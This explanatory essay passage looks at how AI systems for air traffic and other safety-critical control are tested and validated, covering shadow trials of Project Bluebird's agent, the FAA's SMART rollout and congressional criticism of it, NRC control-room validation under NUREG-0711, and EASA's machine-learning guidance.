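Suppose that at 10:00 the live data show two aircraft that will come too close in eight minutes, one flying level and the other climbing towards its height. The controller turns the level aircraft. The program would have stopped the climbing aircraft's ascent 1,000 feet below it. Up to this point the comparison is as fair as a test can be, because both the controller and the program faced a real conflict, and the controller was doing an ordinary day's work with no reason to expect an emergency.

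By 10:02 the live data show the level aircraft on a new heading and the other still climbing. In the program's version, the level aircraft stays on its original heading and the climbing one levels off. There will be no radar data for that version, so the investigators have to choose how to continue.

Investigators can reset the program to the real traffic situation before each new decision, so that every decision starts from real conditions. But the program then never has to finish what it began, and the trial would not reveal a fault such as stopping an aircraft's climb and never resuming it. If the program would have acted at 10:03 but the controller has already resolved the conflict by then, the investigators also can't tell whether the program would have acted in time.

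The alternative is to let a simulation continue from the program's decision. The program then has to handle the results of its earlier choices, but those results are simulated, and the real traffic nearby does not react to them. The simulation soon diverges from the real operation. If a program and a controller choose the same instruction 90 per cent of the time, and each choice is independent, the chance that they agree on all of the first ten instructions is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. For the first twenty it is 12 per cent. Most of a long shadow trial of this kind is therefore a simulator test that started from real traffic.

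Investigators can measure part of the resulting error by running the controllers' actual instructions through the same simulation. Suppose real flights through a sector burn 600 kilograms of fuel on average and the program's simulated flights burn 570, so the program appears to save 30 kilograms. If the simulation gives 580 for the controllers' own instructions, it underestimates fuel use by about 20 kilograms, and only 10 of the 30 come from the program's decisions. This correction is less reliable if the program uses manoeuvres that controllers rarely use, because nobody has compared the simulation with real flights making those manoeuvres.

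A shadow trial also runs no faster than real time. One sector open for 16 hours a day provides 960 hours in 60 days. If no simulated loss of separation occurs in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one every 20 days, by the rule of three. Shadow trials are much better for comparing things that happen constantly, such as delay, fuel use and the number of instructions, than rare failures.

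They also leave operators' reactions to advice untested, because the operators never see any. A developer could seat another controller at a spare position, show them the live traffic and the program's advice, and ask what they would do. That would reveal confusing advice, but this controller would know that their answer would not affect the traffic.

### Bluebird's trial at Swanwick

Project Bluebird planned a shadow trial for 2026. According to Karp and Iannotta, an AI agent would receive the live positions and paths of aircraft, along with other information available to controllers, and send its instructions to simulated aircraft in the digital twin. The researchers would compare the agent's performance with the performance of the controllers on duty at Swanwick, the London Area Control Centre. Data would leave the operations room through a one-way connection, so the agent could not affect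 real aircraft.

The live feed would make the agent's task more like the controllers', because neither would know exactly how strong the wind was or how fast a pilot would climb. Once the agent gives its own instruction, however, the twin has to simulate the climb. Karp and Iannotta report that success will depend largely on how well the twin reflects real traffic.

The partners do not appear to have published a result. Their earlier trial with recorded traffic cannot replace one, because the agent and the controllers handled different layers of airspace and so faced different problems. Controllers' comments have improved the twin. Marc Thomas of NATS said that controllers sometimes pointed out that an aircraft would not have come in where it did, or that a sector had the wrong shape.

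If a result appears, it will need to include more than a count of losses of separation, because Hawk failed the Safety part of its examination without a loss of separation. Controllers would also have to judge the agent's methods, ideally without knowing which decisions were the agent's. The researchers would need to report how they continued after the agent's decisions diverged from the controllers', and how the controllers' instructions performed in the same twin.

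Even a good result would not fully show how well the agent would perform in its likely use, because the trial tests it working alone. The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that an independent digital controller would take a very long time to regulate, so the partners would pursue more realistic uses in the short and medium term. NATS likewise describes agents that could in future advise controllers.

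### The FAA's SMART tool

The United States has gone further with a different kind of aid. On 21 September 2026 the FAA began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) for flights at the three main airports around Washington. On 10 November it announced that it was extending the tool to the airspace of all 22 en route centres, which control aircraft between airports.

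FAA's *SMART One Pager* describes SMART as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. SMART does not keep aircraft apart. Pope (2026) explains in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* that it uses 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where there will be too much traffic and which flights could avoid it. FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to the local facilities, whose managers decide whether to act on them.

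A bad recommendation is therefore more likely to cause delay than a collision, though it could indirectly raise the risk of collision by sending too many aircraft into one sector. Three groups could stop it. If each independently caught half of the bad recommendations, one in eight would get through, but if the later groups assumed that the specialists had already checked, up to half could get through. Skitka's students missed as many problems in pairs as they did alone, so the FAA can't assume the figure would be as low as one in eight.

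The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Reuters that "we'll make much better decisions if we have better decision-making tools" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*). His claim is about planners using SMART, so to test it the FAA would have to compare their decisions with and without the tool.

### What testing came first

Neither the FAA nor SMART's maker, Air Space Intelligence, appears to have published any such comparison, any comparison between SMART's recommendations and those of human planners, or the tests it ran before the launch. Air Space Intelligence won the 12-year, $875 million contract in June 2026. That month, AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* reported plans for a first operational demonstration in airspace at 24,000 feet and above.

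OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) describes an airline whose dispatchers had already used a tool like the company's. Their experience is useful evidence that such software can help plan one airline's flights, but weaker evidence about a national system, where a shorter route for one airline may take up airspace that another needs.

In a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), members of Congress said they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. They asked whether the FAA had completed a formal safety assessment, whether it had skipped any steps to meet the launch date, and how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They also asked how the FAA records which recommendations people accept or override. Without that record, advisory use provides little evidence about how people treat the advice.

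The letter also cites a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, which classifies AI used in traffic control systems as high-impact. Agencies must test such AI before deployment, have its impact assessment independently reviewed, and train its operators sufficiently. The lawmakers asked whether the Department of Transportation had classified SMART as high-impact and whether it had waived any of the requirements.

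Frontline workers seem to have been little involved in the preparation. BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) reports that the controllers' union said the FAA had not consulted it on SMART's design, testing or implementation. The lawmakers had heard from several sources that some safety workers learned of the launch only days beforehand, or not at all. These accounts come from critics of the rollout. The FAA could answer them by publishing its training records and test reports.

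The release was staged, but not for as long as planned. Ryan (2026) reports in *Duffy* that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace" shortly before the launch. According to the October letter, a 90-day evaluation would precede national use. It would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA announced the national expansion after 50 days. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) mentions an intermediate stage at the Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami centres. Those seven weeks were also in autumn, when there are few of the summer thunderstorms that cause some of the worst congestion.

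The dispute continued after the expansion. In October most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee had asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the FAA's safety work on SMART and the measures it uses to judge the tool. *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) also quotes Representative Don Beyer calling for independently verified testing. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had still received no substantive information proving that the FAA had properly validated SMART, and asked for a reply by the end of the month.

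That letter also raised the nationwide grounding of flights on 13 November, three days after the expansion, but the timing alone is poor evidence against SMART. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA has ruled out the tool as a cause. The FAA attributes the grounding to a telecommunications failure and points out that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

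### How the savings might have arisen

The FAA says that SMART helped reroute 180 flights between the launch and 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. Neither Pope nor Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, gives a method for these figures, and the FAA does not appear to have published one. The FAA gave a newspaper one example, a cargo flight to Dallas-Fort Worth, but did not identify the flight.

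The savings total about 30 hours and 14,400 gallons, from fewer than four flights a day. The average fuel saving is also low for the average time saved, since a Boeing 737 burns very roughly 750 gallons an hour in cruise, or 125 in ten minutes. Many of the aircraft might have been small regional jets, or flights might have saved some of the time on the ground.

The time "saved" depends on what planners would have done without SMART. Suppose a flight's original route would have taken 120 minutes, and the route that SMART recommended took 110. The tool saved ten minutes if planners would otherwise have kept the original route, but only three if they would have found a 113-minute route themselves. The figure could also be a prediction that nobody checked after landing. Predicted savings tend to be too high, because planners pick the routes that look best, and some of those look good only because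 the forecast is wrong. An average over rerouted flights also leaves out any delay they caused to other flights.

The FAA could easily have built a fairer test into the release. After local managers accepted reroutes, it could have left a random half of those flights on their original routes. If flight times relative to plan have a standard deviation of 30 minutes, detecting a true saving of ten minutes would require about 140 flights in each group, at the usual error rates. At 3.6 reroutes a day, the FAA would have had enough flights after about 78 days, within the planned evaluation. To compare planners with and without the tool, it would have had to withhold the recommendations on randomly chosen days.

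Even the national expansion could have produced good evidence if the centres had started at different times in a random order. Suppose average delay at one centre falls from 20 minutes to 17 after it receives SMART, while delay at a centre still waiting for it falls from 18 to 17. The weather may explain one minute of the fall at each centre, and the tool the remaining two minutes or so at the first. With all 22 centres included at once, none is left for comparison.

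### Integrated system validation in nuclear control rooms

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, relies on simulators to test a new control room before it enters service. In the main test, which the NRC's design review guide, NUREG-0711, calls integrated system validation, operators work through scenarios in a simulator of the finished control room. The results have to show that the people, software and equipment together can run the plant safely, which is a different purpose from that of a matched-scenario comparison.

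Much of the method comes from *Integrated System Validation* (NUREG/CR-6393, 1997) by O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues. They treat the test as an inference from a sample and list what could make that inference fail. The simulator, crews and scenarios may not represent the real plant. The measures may not capture what matters about performance. The test procedure may bias the results, for example if the people running it give hints. There may also be too little data to support the conclusion.

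NUREG-0711 turns these concerns into requirements. The test crews should resemble the people who will operate the plant, such as licensed operators, rather than engineers or training staff. Crew members should not have helped design the control room, and the organisers should not pick crews known to be especially good. The tests should cover the minimum crew size as well as the normal one. This addresses a weakness of the 1982 exercises, in which crews were larger than at work.

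The scenarios have to include normal operation, accidents, and failures of instruments, controls and displays. They should also include situations that make errors likely, such as heavy workload, sudden changes in workload and fatigue. Such a test is much closer to planting a false sensor reading than to Boeing's test of MCAS, which reproduced only one symptom of the fault. But the guide sets no fixed number of crews, so a validation can meet its other requirements and still miss a problem that affects one crew in fifty.

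Designers must set the pass criteria in advance. These can come from engineering requirements (such as a time limit), the performance of an existing system, established norms or expert judgement. If crews fail a criterion that decides whether the design passes, the designers must resolve the problem before the design counts as validated. Under the guide, designers should also allow some margin, because performance may vary more in a real plant than in the test.

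The margin can decide the result. Suppose crews must start emergency cooling within 30 minutes, and six crews take 18, 21, 22, 24, 25 and 28 minutes in the simulator. All six pass, but if crews were 20 per cent slower at work, the slowest would take almost 34 minutes and the next slowest exactly 30. An automatic system that could start the cooling in five minutes would not change either result, because the test measures whether operators can do what the design requires of them in that control room.

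Outperforming people in a simulator is therefore not enough to satisfy the NRC. The closest test in the guide is the comparison with an existing system, but it compares complete control rooms, including their operators. Engineers consider the strengths of people and machines earlier in the design, when they decide which tasks to automate. Under NUREG-0711, designers should also state how the test differed from real operation, including the absence of conflicts between safety and production, and the plant should keep monitoring human performance after it opens.

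### Europe's guidance on AI in aviation

In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, a concept paper that sorts systems by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems give people information or suggest what to do. Level 2 systems can also make decisions and carry them out under human oversight. The guidance does not yet cover Level 3, which is for more independent systems, so it would offer no route to approval for an agent that controlled a sector unsupervised.

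Developers must first define the conditions the system is meant for. They must show that their data represent those conditions, keep the test data separate from the training data, and estimate how well the system will perform on data it has not seen. The system should also detect inputs outside its intended range. These requirements address a danger that average scores don't show. A program can beat controllers on a hundred ordinary conflicts and still give no warning when it meets an unfamiliar one.

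EASA also requires developers to give operators explanations they can use in the time available, and to make sure operators can supervise the system and take over where their role requires it. Once the system is in service, developers must collect data for a continuing safety assessment. A simulator can supply evidence for several of these requirements, but a higher score than a person's would not satisfy them and is not enough for EASA approval.

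In November 2025 EASA turned this approach into a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and is meant to fit the European Union's AI Act. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

The 2024 guidance applies only to models that stop learning before approval, so the approved system is the same as the tested one. If developers retrain such a model, they have to show again that it meets the requirements.
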